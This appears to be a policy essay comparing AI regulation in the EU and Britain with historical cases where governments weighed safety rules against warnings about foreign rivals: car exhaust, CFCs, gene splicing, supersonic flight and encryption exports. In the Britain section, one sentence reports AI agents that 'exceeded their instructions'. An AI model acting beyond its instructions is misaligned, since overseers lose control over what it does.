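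Most of this pressure concerned digital taxes and the EU's laws on large platforms. An EU official told the Financial Times in November 2025 that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the AI Act. But the Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, which fall heavily on European manufacturers, banks and software firms. It did not change the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American developers. European industry's complaints explain this result better than Washington's threats, which one would expect to have produced the reverse.

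### Did the EU repair its law or give in?

People who see the Omnibus as a repair can point to the missed deadlines, since applying the high-risk rules in August 2026 would have meant fining companies for breaking rules that had not been fully explained. Legislators also added a ban and kept the strictest duties on the most powerful models. National Law Review (2026) warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause on AI regulation.

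The case for capture starts with the main committee writing the missing standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted more than half the committee's members as representing companies or consultancies. Nobody has shown that they worked slowly on purpose, and the first standards of this kind are hard to write. Still, industry had a large part in the delay that later justified postponing the rules. The Commission could also have kept the August date and promised not to fine companies until standards existed, which would have avoided exempting every system sold in the meantime.

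The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk rules once standards and guidance were ready, with the dates in the table as final deadlines. Parliament and the national governments made those the fixed start dates instead. If the standards arrive early in 2027, the rules will still wait until December, which helps industry more than a delay only long enough to finish the standards would. But if the standards are late again, the rules will start without them, unless companies win another delay.

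Some critics think the reform did too little to loosen the rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus made changes "more cosmetic than real" while Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Anyone who thinks industry captured the law would have to explain why the reform included so little of what Raposo wanted.

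The repair explanation fits the delay, because the standards were missing and the timetable was unrealistic from the start. But missing standards don't explain the weaker duty on staff training or the loss of the liability directive. Competitiveness seems to have had the most effect on those two changes and on the Commission's move from refusing any pause in July to proposing one in November. The standards were already late in July, and the main change by November was in the political pressure.

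### Britain's missing bill

The United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, has not passed an AI law. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for Parliament, to seek to establish "the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*). Ministers planned to turn companies' voluntary promises on testing into legal duties and expected to publish a bill within months. In February 2025, however, Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers were delaying the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration and partly for fear of making Britain less attractive to AI companies.

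Companies kept pledging investment in the meantime. In January 2025 the government announced £14 billion from three data center and technology companies. During President Trump's state visit that September, American technology companies pledged £31 billion, £22 billion of it from Microsoft. No company is known to have made its pledge conditional on there being no bill, but ministers hoping for more investment would not have needed a company to raise the issue. Holding back the bill did not guarantee American goodwill. Three months after the visit, the United States suspended the technology agreement that accompanied the pledges, in a trade dispute that included Britain's tax on digital services.

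The law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted that the King's Speech of May 2026 contained no dedicated AI bill. The speech instead included a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let companies test new products, including AI, under relaxed rules. In September, more than 70 members of Parliament asked Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, to support a ban on superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports that the government declined.

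The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has presented safety and growth together. In a statement to Parliament about several AI agents that had exceeded their instructions over the summer, he said that Britain should not watch "the next technological revolution happen elsewhere" (Narayan (2026), *Artificial intelligence update*). A month later he said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law made it illegal to train such models there, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese (2026)), a technology lawyer replies that Narayan overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit, which is different from a ban, and the copyright rules don't cover models trained abroad.

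On November 18 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including no legal power to examine models, no mandatory incident reports and no power to stop a release. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praises the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, but notes that developers cooperate with it voluntarily and could stop.

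Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new AI law on December 6, telling the BBC that a legal step might mean Britain "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, and officials feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. A minister made this exit threat on the companies' behalf, without any company having to say anything publicly, which is close to what Lindblom described.

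Reynolds's worry is reasonable for some rules. Britain's economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's, so a company loses less by staying out of Britain, and a long approval process could delay new models there by months. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already sell in the EU under legal duties backed by large fines. A British law requiring similar documents and incident reports would add little to their costs, so they would have little reason to give up British customers. The testing institute is more vulnerable, because companies now give it early access voluntarily and might give only what a law required.

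Britain can also lose access to AI without passing any law, as it did when the American export controls of June 2026 temporarily cut British users off from Fable 5. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, wherever its developers are based.

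## When did governments keep safety rules despite warnings about foreign rivals?

British ministers are rejecting an AI law because of a forecast about what companies would do, which nobody can check yet. Older warnings are easier to judge. From the 1970s on, American officials and legislators heard warnings that their decisions would hand business to Japanese carmakers, European chemical companies, laboratories in other cities or the builders of the Concorde. In four cases they went ahead anyway. Three concerned safety rules, on car exhaust, ozone-destroying chemicals and gene splicing. In the fourth, Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner. The warning failed at least in part in all four cases, so they don't show how often such warnings fail.

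### Car exhaust and the 1970 Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons by 90% from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year. It also required a 90% cut in nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, by the 1976 model year. The Senate passed the bill 73 to 0 (Congressional Record, 1970). Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004) explain in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* that Congress deliberately set limits that existing technology could not meet, to make companies develop better technology.

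On April 27, 1971, Henry Ford II, the chairman of Ford, and Lee Iacocca, its president, complained about regulation to President Nixon, who secretly recorded the conversation. In the transcript in PBS's *Rollover*, Ford reminded Nixon that the car industry, with its suppliers and dealers, made up about a sixth of the economy. Iacocca said that imports already had 15% of the American market and that the Japanese were "ready to eat us up alive". Both men mostly attacked safety rules, above all an air bag requirement. Ford didn't want to discuss exhaust limits, a fight he said the industry had lost "seventy-three to nothing". He hoped to meet the 1975 limits but called the 1976 ones impossible.

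Ford also conceded that foreign carmakers had to obey the same American rules, but he complained that they could do it with cheaper labor. If a new part took ten hours of work, it would add $70 to an American car and $15 to a Japanese one at the wages Iacocca cited, $7 an hour in Detroit and $1.50 in Japan. The $55 difference is about 3% of the $1,919 price of a Pinto, Ford's cheapest car. If foreign wages were half of American ones, as Ford told Nixon, the difference would be only $35. A market-access rule can therefore favor a foreign rival, but by much less than its full cost, which Ford put at $430 a car for safety and exhaust rules together.

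In public, the companies argued against the exhaust limits more on cost and feasibility than on competition from Japan, and a Japanese company did the most to undermine their case. Honda had made cars for only a few years when it began studying exhaust. Its engineers built an engine, the CVCC, with a small extra chamber beside each cylinder. A flame from the small chamber ignites a mixture in the main one that has too little fuel to burn steadily in an ordinary engine. The fuel burns more completely, so the engine pollutes less. In December 1972 Honda took three cars with the engine to the Environmental Protection Agency's laboratory in Michigan. According to Honda's *Introducing the CVCC*, they were the first to pass the 1975 limits, and one of them had completed a 50,000-mile durability test.

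This is the company's own account of its success, but the EPA confirmed the main point four months later, writing that Honda and the maker of Mazda cars had engines that could pollute less than conventional ones without any exhaust treatment. This didn't mean Detroit could do the same by 1975. Engineers thought Honda's design suited only small cars, and nobody at the EPA's hearings seriously argued that the industry could meet demand in 1975 without its conventional engines.

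Those engines needed a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. The act let William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, postpone the 1975 limits once, for one year, if companies had tried in good faith and the technology wasn't available. Volvo, a Swedish company, filed the first request, and four American manufacturers followed. Ruckelshaus refused all five in May 1972. The American companies sued, and the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to him in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The judges thought wrongly refusing a delay was riskier than wrongly granting one, because a refusal could reduce production and jobs.

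Ruckelshaus granted the one-year delay on April 11, 1973. His ruling, printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), considers three options, which were in effect to require converters on all 1975 cars, on none, or on some. He feared that adding them to every model at once would cause parts shortages and faulty assembly, so he set limits strict enough to require converters on all new cars shipped to California, about a tenth of national sales. The rest of the country got looser interim limits. The delay was therefore based on the risk of stopped assembly lines and had little to do with Japanese competition. Most foreign manufacturers didn't want to use converters in 1975 either.

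The American companies had also disagreed with each other. All of them said that converters weren't ready, but Ford and General Motors offered to fit them in California, while Chrysler predicted that many would fail on the road. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that Chrysler was spending only 10% to 16% as much on exhaust research as its two larger competitors, and some people suspected it of stalling. Constance Holden of Science magazine, whose article the Congressional Record's *Clean Air Act* (1975) reprints, wrote that General Motors had ruled out converters for its 1975 cars and then installed them on 85% of those cars. That is a little unfair, since the company had proposed them for California, but the change was still fast. The converters also saved fuel, because engineers no longer had to sacrifice mileage to make engines run cleanly.

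Carmakers kept asking for more time even after their success with converters. By March 1975 they had won two postponements, were asking for a third and wanted a five-year freeze. A filibuster killed a compromise in 1976. In May 1977 the House voted 255 to 139 for a longer delay and a weaker nitrogen oxide limit, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Clean Air Act III* (1977). John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, had proposed both changes with the support of the carmakers and the auto workers' union. The final law gave the industry less than the House had wanted, and neither Chrysler nor General Motors said it would be unable to comply.

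| Pollutant | Limit in force in 1974 (grams per mile) | Limit under the 1970 act | Original model year | Model year the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 3.0 | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 28 | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for about a third of 1981 and 1982 gasoline cars |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.1 | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994, after a limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

Cars still became cleaner despite the long delays. The interim limits of 1975 were already 83% below the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions of a car with no controls.

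The rules were expensive too. Chen and colleagues report estimates that the equipment on a 1981 car cost $875 to $1,350 in 2002 dollars, yet find only a minor effect on total sales. They also describe an EPA comparison in which the agency's own forecasts fell within 20% of actual costs, while manufacturers' forecasts ranged from 50% too low to 140% too high. Because the EPA was evaluating its own forecasts, the comparison is better evidence that industry forecasts varied widely than that the agency's were good.

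Japanese companies took a large part of the American market, as Iacocca had predicted. But sharp rises in oil prices in 1973 and 1979 pushed buyers toward the small cars that Japan made well, and those cars met the same exhaust limits as other cars. Honda did gain from the rules, because it had treated them as a chance to start level with bigger companies. Toyota bought a license for Honda's engine, and other Japanese and American carmakers then sent proposals.

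The warning about Japan was weak against this rule because Japanese cars sold in the same market had to meet it too. Congress had also written the limits into the law, so a sympathetic president couldn't quietly change them as he might change a regulation. The industry had more success with evidence that officials could examine, such as how long it takes to set up a production line, and with the help of legislators from car-making districts. These efforts delayed the limits by years but never got them repealed.

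### Ozone-depleting chemicals and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that companies used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the ozone layer, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer shields people from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, but most countries did not.

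When the EPA considered limiting the remaining uses of CFCs in 1980, the industry formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose it. DuPont, the largest producer, took the lead. The Alliance said that the science was uncertain and that further American limits would help foreign producers without saving the ozone layer.

The complaint about acting alone was a strong one, because CFCs do the same damage wherever people release them. Suppose American companies make 30 of every 100 tons and a law halves their output. If foreign producers replace 10 of the missing 15 tons, the Americans lose half their sales and world output falls by only 5%. The exhaust limits didn't have this problem, since Americans wanted cleaner air at home and any car sold there had to comply.

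Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a hostile account, reports that the company suspended its research on substitutes once Ronald Reagan became president, because it expected no pressure from his administration. DuPont (1986) gave a similar explanation, writing that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentives needed to bring substitutes into use. One possible replacement, CFC-22, was already in large-scale production, and refrigerators could have used more of it if someone had developed suitable equipment. But no manufacturer would pay extra for a safer chemical while its competitors went on buying the cheap one.

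The newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News reported in December 1986 (*DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone*) that DuPont had changed its position and now supported worldwide limits on CFC production. DuPont made 20% to 25% of the world's CFCs. British scientists had discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, add two commercial reasons for the change. DuPont faced the threat of new rules at home that would not bind its foreign competitors. CFCs were also becoming less profitable, and international limits would create a market for substitutes that could earn more.

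DuPont's support was limited. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, a report on the September 1987 treaty talks, quotes company spokeswoman Cathy Forte, who saw no need for cuts imposed by treaty because there was "no imminent hazard". She said that substitutes would take five to seven years and cost two to five times as much. DuPont evidently preferred a ceiling on production to a reduction, so the diplomats went further than the leading company wanted when they agreed on cuts.

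The Montreal Protocol limited CFCs to 1986 levels from 1989, cut them by 20% by mid-1994 and required a total cut of 50% by mid-1999. These terms disadvantaged countries that had acted early. Pacific Northwest Laboratory, in work for the US energy secretary, noted that other countries might find the early cuts easier than the United States would. A country that still filled spray cans with CFCs in 1986 could start by replacing the CFCs in them. The United States had already done this and got no credit for it, because the treaty measured cuts from 1986 levels.

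The negotiators used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Article 4 required members to ban imports of CFCs from countries that had not joined, starting within a year of the treaty taking effect in January 1989. It also provided for bans on products containing CFCs from those countries, and for a study of whether to restrict goods made using them. In the earlier example of two states, the state that relaxed its rules alone scored 130 instead of 100. If it could sell to treaty members only by joining, staying out might lower its score to 90, so it would do better to join. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty.

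The industry adapted faster than its forecasts had suggested, at least where alternatives were readily available. Within a year of the agreement, food packaging makers pledged to stop using CFCs, and the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* quotes their spokesman as expecting no "noticeable cost passed on to the consumer". DuPont also dropped its opposition to cuts, and in 1988 it committed to ending production of the most harmful CFCs by about 2000, which Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, attributes to advances in the science. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes a global race among producers to win the market for substitutes once the rules were in place.

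The US government only partly resisted the industry in this case. It ignored the warning about foreign rivals when it banned CFC sprays, then left the other uses alone for most of a decade. When it did act on them, it accepted that a rule covering only the United States would fail and negotiated one that covered foreign rivals too. The company's warning was accurate enough that officials could learn from it what kind of rule they needed. Falkner treats the treaty as a leading example of business influence, and Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's interests helped to shape it.

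CFCs were easier to restrict than most products. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's supply, so governments knew whom to regulate. CFCs were also a small part of the price of the products that contained them. If a hypothetical $600 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute costing three times as much would add $4.

### Gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In the mid-1970s scientists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried about creating dangerous microbes. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, issued safety guidelines that were mandatory for scientists who took federal money but voluntary for companies.

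Harvard was planning a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research, and Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, wanted to ban it. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5 to 4 on July 7, 1976, for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reports. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, while a board of residents took testimony from experts.

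The board recommended regulation instead of a ban, and the council agreed in February 1977. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that even Vellucci voted for the ordinance, although it allowed the research he had tried to stop. The ordinance required each institution to write a safety manual, train all its laboratory staff and answer to a city biohazards committee. The National Library of Medicine, which holds a copy of the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology*, describes it as going beyond the NIH guidelines. The council had turned voluntary standards into law, as California did with developers' safety promises in SB 53.

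Cambridge, Massachusetts's rivals were mostly other American cities. In *The Gene-Splicers Return*, Harvard Crimson reporter McKibben (1980) recalled that many people had feared the city's gene-splicing rules, the strictest local rules in the country, would drive the new science away. That fear seemed mistaken, because Biogen, a young company founded in Geneva, was planning a large gene-splicing facility in East Cambridge.

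Biogen then made its own exit threat. The city had rules for recombinant DNA research but none for manufacturing, and decided to bring back its board of residents to consider some. The Harvard Crimson (1980) quotes a company official named Muller: "If the city does not want us, we will go elsewhere." The threat was believable because Biogen hadn't built anything yet. The city manager, James Sullivan, replied that Cambridge didn't want to turn companies away but did want to tell them "here are the guidelines". Biogen stayed, and it held the city's first recombinant DNA license when it opened in 1982, according to MIT's *How to build a biotech renaissance*. Today 130 biotechnology companies have permits to do biological research in Cambridge, Cambridge Day reports.

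The presence of those companies shows that the rules did not drive the industry out, but not that the rules attracted it. Harvard and MIT would have drawn biotechnology firms anyway, and the area next to MIT had plenty of vacant land. California's biotechnology industry also grew up around universities. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* reports that some early firms, more often in California than around Boston, looked for places with laxer rules, which they would have had no reason to do if rules had been the main attraction.

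There is still evidence that Cambridge's rules did some good for business. The Harvard Crimson's *Hospitality Cambridge Style* (1980) explains that Biogen's managers chose the city because it had already settled a two-year fight over DNA research, whereas residents elsewhere might still fear that a gene-splicing laboratory would create monsters. Neighbors who turn against a company's work after it has built its laboratory can do it great harm, and rules that the public already accepts lower that risk. Biogen's praise for a city it was about to join is weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that when Cambridge mistakenly left the DNA rules out of its published bylaws, which made them inactive, Biogen officials reminded the city to put them back. They would have had little reason to do so if the company had found the rules merely harmless.

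MIT's article quotes the historian Robin Scheffler, who thinks local regulation also encouraged firms to cluster densely around the universities. That is plausible, but establishing it would require a comparison with similar towns that had no rules. The ordinance most likely helped a few early companies choose between good sites and had little effect on how large the industry became. It was also cheap to obey. A heavier law, such as Germany's 1990 gene technology law, is a harder test.

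The warning failed in Cambridge mainly because the council dropped the ban that would have justified it. After the moratorium, scientists in Cambridge could do nearly everything the federal guidelines allowed elsewhere, with more paperwork.

### The American supersonic airliner

The United States began its supersonic airliner program because of a foreign rival. Britain and France were developing the Concorde, and in June 1963 Pan American, a leading American airline, took options on six. The next day President Kennedy announced that the government would help industry build a better airliner. He admitted that competition "from across the Atlantic" had spurred the decision, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*. *The Supersonic Transport*, a critical history of the program, quotes him as asking Congress to pay for keeping "this Nation's lead in long-range aircraft". The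 Soviet Union was also designing a supersonic airliner, the Tu-144.

Airlines ordered 122 of the American planes, but Boeing's first design, with wings that swung back in flight, proved too heavy and complex, according to HistoryLink. Development costs rose, and by 1970 scientists and environmental groups were warning about noise, damage to the ozone layer and changes to the climate. The Senate cut the project's funding that December, but a compromise kept it going until the following March. The House then voted 215 to 204 against it, and on March 24, 1971, the Senate also voted against it, 51 to 46, despite pressure from the Nixon administration, labor unions and industry, as The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* reports.

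The vote denied the project $134 million, which would have funded it until the end of the financial year. Foreign rivals came up again immediately, when NZPA-Reuter relayed a television network's report that Japanese industry had offered $1 billion and that American aviation firms were trying to form a consortium to block the offer. Neither the offer nor the proposed consortium produced an airliner. When the administration tried to revive the program in May, the Senate refused by a wider margin, 58 to 37 (The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971)), and then voted 92 to 3 to compensate the manufacturers and airlines that had invested in it.

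In 1971 Congress refused a subsidy for the airliner rather than imposing a safety rule, and Boeing remained free to build the plane with private money. A safety rule stays in force until a majority changes it, so the companies that dislike it have to do the persuading. A subsidy needs a new majority whenever the money runs out, so the airliner's opponents had to defeat it only once. The public would also have paid for most of the plane, which made a warning about Concorde less persuasive than it would have been against a rule that cost a private company money.

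The end of the American supersonic airliner project led to 7,500 layoffs during a deep slump at Boeing, but the foreign threat never materialized. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* counts 20 Concordes and 17 Tu-144s, built with enormous subsidies. Air France and British Airways took seven Concordes each, at far below the list price of at least $20 million, and the other six never carried passengers. Both types had disastrous crashes, and no supersonic airliner is in service today. Europe and the Soviet Union had beaten the United States to a market that hardly existed. The American plane might have sold better, but it would have faced the same high fuel prices and the same objections to noise.

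One of those objections became a rule two years later. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a bang like thunder. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. Researchers couldn't say how strong a boom the public would accept, so the agency restricted supersonic flight instead of setting a limit on the boom. The American project had been cancelled, so the ban could affect only foreign airliners, and no domestic manufacturer stood to lose orders. If Congress had kept paying Boeing, the FAA would probably have faced much stronger opposition.

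The US ban on overland supersonic flight lasted until competitiveness became a reason to repeal it. On June 6, 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight", which gave the FAA six months to act on the ban, according to FlightGlobal's *Executive order instructs US FAA to repeal 'outdated' overland supersonic ban*. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* reports that the agency issued its proposal on July 2, 2026, about seven months late. Congress was also considering a bill on the subject.

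The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) promises American leadership in its first sentence, but the proposal also has a technical basis. Pilots can now fly slightly faster than sound in ways that keep the boom from reaching the ground, a possibility the FAA mentioned in 1973 when it allowed for test flights. The new rule would allow any speed as long as the boom's pressure at the surface stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 pounds for Concorde. Before flying, an airline would have to prove to the FAA that it could stay under the limit.

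The proposal therefore replaces the speed ban with a limit on the noise the ban was meant to prevent. The FAA expects the change to save industry only about $1.6 million and itself about $850,000, mostly in paperwork for test flights. It says it can't estimate what companies will spend to control the boom. The agency has until June 2027 to issue final noise standards.

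## When did governments give way, and were the warnings accurate?

In 2000 the United States finished lifting most of its controls on encryption exports, after software companies had warned for years that they would lose customers to foreign competitors. Germany loosened its gene technology law in 1993, when companies had already begun opening laboratories abroad. In 1992 Congress sped up the approval of new medicines, two decades after critics began to complain that Europeans got them first. All three warnings were partly right, but those who gave them often misjudged the size or cause of the harm.

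### Encryption exports

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996, the State Department controlled exports of most strong encryption under the same law as weapons. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, advised the department on licenses. Companies could sell encryption of any strength at home, but officials generally limited ordinary software sold abroad to keys of at most 40 bits.

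A 40-bit key is one of about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and each additional bit doubles the number. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a report that Congress had ordered, describes how a student at MIT found such a key in eight days in January 1996 with one $83,000 computer. That machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days, but trying every 56-bit key would have taken it about 2,700 years, so a foreign bank had good reason to want the longer key.

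The controls covered only products from the United States, so a foreign company with laxer rules at home could sell the bank what it wanted. This made the software industry's warning stronger than Detroit's complaint about exhaust limits, which Japanese carmakers also had to meet. The controls also weakened products sold in the United States, because two versions of a program cost more to market and support than one, and many companies sold only the weak one. Netscape offered Americans a strong boxed version of its browser, but far more of them used the weak version that anyone could download.

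In April 1993 the White House offered the Clipper chip as a compromise. Telephones with the chip would have had strong encryption, but two government agencies would each have kept half of every chip's key and released the halves to police who had legal authorization. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* reports that only two of 320 public comments on the plan were favorable. Companies doubted that foreigners would buy a telephone that Washington could unlock. In October 1996 the administration offered a softer version, which let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way of recovering keys. Private parties could hold those keys.

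Meanwhile industry groups and a think tank tried to put a price on the controls:

| Who made the estimate | Amount | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, citing a survey | $160 million | Known losses in 1993 |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | $6–9 billion | Revenue "currently at risk" |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | $3–6 billion, plus $30–60 billion | Possible yearly exposure by 2000 on encryption products, plus exposure on the computer systems sold with them |
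| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | $35–95 billion | Projected losses over five years |

The National Research Council explained why such figures varied so much. A foreign buyer who never invites an American company to bid may be avoiding the export rules or may just want a lower price. If a customer rejects a word processor because its encryption is weak, the company loses the price of the whole program, although hardly anyone buys a word processor for its encryption. The council's uncertainty about the size of the affected market spanned a factor of more than 100. But it thought that even the lowest plausible figure, a few hundred million dollars a year, mattered and would grow.

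The industry had better evidence for its claim that foreign substitutes existed. The Software Publishers Association counted 143 foreign encryption products in 1993 and 133 American ones. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) found 805 foreign products from 35 countries as of May 1999, and at least 167 of the products used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of this survey.

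However, the number of products is weak evidence of sales. The council read the brochures of some foreign products and found basic mistakes. One British program accepted keys a single character long, and another manual suggested that a user named Bill might choose "billbum". Few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary office software, where most people would use it. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, released in January 1996, found that American software still dominated world markets. If the industry meant in 1993 that foreign companies were already taking over the market, it was wrong.

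Its prediction looked better by 1998, when a committee that advised the government on encryption exports described the German company Brokat. Brokat had scarcely existed four years earlier. It broke into internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and it now had half of the European market. Encryption made up 10% or less of its revenue, so American companies had lost much more than encryption sales. The committee included industry members, and Brokat was its best example and perhaps an unusual one, but the case still showed customers choosing a foreign product because of the American rule.

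#### Why Washington yielded, and whether it should have

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the Clinton administration retreated in stages. In late 1996 the administration moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and put the Commerce Department in charge. In 1998 it allowed 56-bit exports to nearly every country and stopped asking for promises about key recovery. In September 1999 it announced that companies could sell encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review, and the regulations followed on January 14, 2000. In October 2000 it made it easier to export to 23 countries, including the members of the European Union. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government kept the technical review, post-export reporting, and the power to examine sales to foreign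 governments and armies.

For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people from the 1990s fight to find out why the government dropped its plans to hold or recover encryption keys. Most of them gave the industry's warning about lost markets as the main reason. Bruce McConnell, who helped lead the administration's working group on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's chief lawyer, said that "nobody looked too closely" at whether foreigners would refuse such products, because nobody relied on the NSA for market research. One former NSA official disagreed and credited court rulings and public anger about privacy.

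The courts may have mattered more to the export controls than to the key plans. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code was constitutionally protected speech. An appeals court agreed in May 1999, four months before the announcement. By then a majority of the House had signed on to a bill to relax the controls.

The National Research Council thought that export controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad, mainly among ordinary users. The major powers already had their own codes, which the controls couldn't affect. The council expected encryption to spread everywhere eventually, since knowledge crosses borders and a program costs almost nothing to copy. The advanced chips that American export controls cover today can't be copied so cheaply. The council advised the government to relax the encryption controls gradually without abolishing them, which is roughly what happened.

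Baker thinks events have borne out the NSA's fears, because criminals and terrorists now have encryption that nobody can break, and he expects "some very unhappy consequences". Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggest that the NSA partly made up for the lost controls in secret, for example by weakening an encryption standard. If the agency went on undermining encryption by other means, the public gained less from the government's retreat than it might seem.

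But the controls themselves harmed security, even after they ended. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could force many browsers and websites to fall back on weak "export-grade" keys left over from the 1990s. New America, which campaigns for strong encryption, also says that ending the controls helped start the internet economy, and cites Amazon and eBay. That claim is too strong, because both companies began in the mid-1990s, when the controls were still in force. The better argument for yielding is that by 1999 the controls could only delay the spread of encryption, and each year of delay helped more companies like Brokat.

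### Gene technology in Germany

In the 1980s the German chemical company Hoechst planned a $40 million project in Frankfurt to make human insulin with genetically altered bacteria. Environmental groups fought the plant. Hoechst had just received permission for the second of three stages when the state authorities reversed themselves, according to The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany*. Hoechst's chairman, Wolfgang Hilger, called the setback "terrifying" and "ridiculous".

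Officials had no law on gene technology to apply. A Bundestag paper describes licensing offices that lacked the expertise to judge biological safety and turned to an advisory committee at the Federal Health Office, whose legal powers nobody had defined. Politicians disagreed about what a law should contain. Williams's *In West Germany, Biotechnology Faces Its Day Of Reckoning* reports that a parliamentary commission had recommended banning some releases of genetically altered organisms.

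In November 1989 a court in the state of Hesse ordered Hoechst to stop building its test plant at once after a group of citizens sued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*. The judges held that nobody could build or run such a plant until parliament had specifically allowed gene technology, so Hoechst, which had wanted fewer rules, now urgently needed a law.

Germany's parliament passed the Genetic Engineering Act in the first half of 1990, and it took effect that July. The law removed the obstacle the court had raised, but anyone doing genetic work now had to notify the authorities or get their consent, depending on the risk. A European directive from April 1990 required national rules on contained genetic work anyway, though Germany was already writing its own.

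The court's order applied to anyone who wanted to make such products in Germany, but it didn't stop German patients from using insulin made elsewhere. Eli Lilly, an American competitor, had sold human insulin from altered bacteria since 1982. Hoechst could therefore fairly complain that the dispute delayed it without protecting patients from any danger in the product itself. The dispute might still have protected the factory's neighbors if the danger lay in production.

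Other German companies did invest abroad. BASF put a new gene technology laboratory in Massachusetts, and Bayer made its genetically engineered clotting factor for hemophilia in Berkeley, California. Companies cited public hostility and slow permits at home, and the Los Angeles Times also named both as deterrents. But Bayer's American subsidiary already had a site in Berkeley, and Massachusetts had some of the world's best biologists. Hoechst itself had agreed in 1981 to pay Massachusetts General Hospital about $70 million for research in molecular biology, years before its own plant ran into trouble. Massachusetts also had regulation of its own, including Cambridge's DNA ordinance. Access to science was at least as important as German law in these companies' decisions to invest abroad.

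After reunification Germany went into a recession, and politicians and executives argued over whether the country was still a good place to do business. Gene technology became a standard example in this debate, known as the *Standort Deutschland* debate. Scientists joined the companies in asking for changes, but their complaint was that paperwork designed for factories was slowing harmless laboratory work. In December 1993 parliament shortened the deadlines for official decisions, simplified the procedures for work in the lowest risk class and cut back public hearings. Riskier work still needed approval, partly because the European directive limited how far Germany could loosen its rules.

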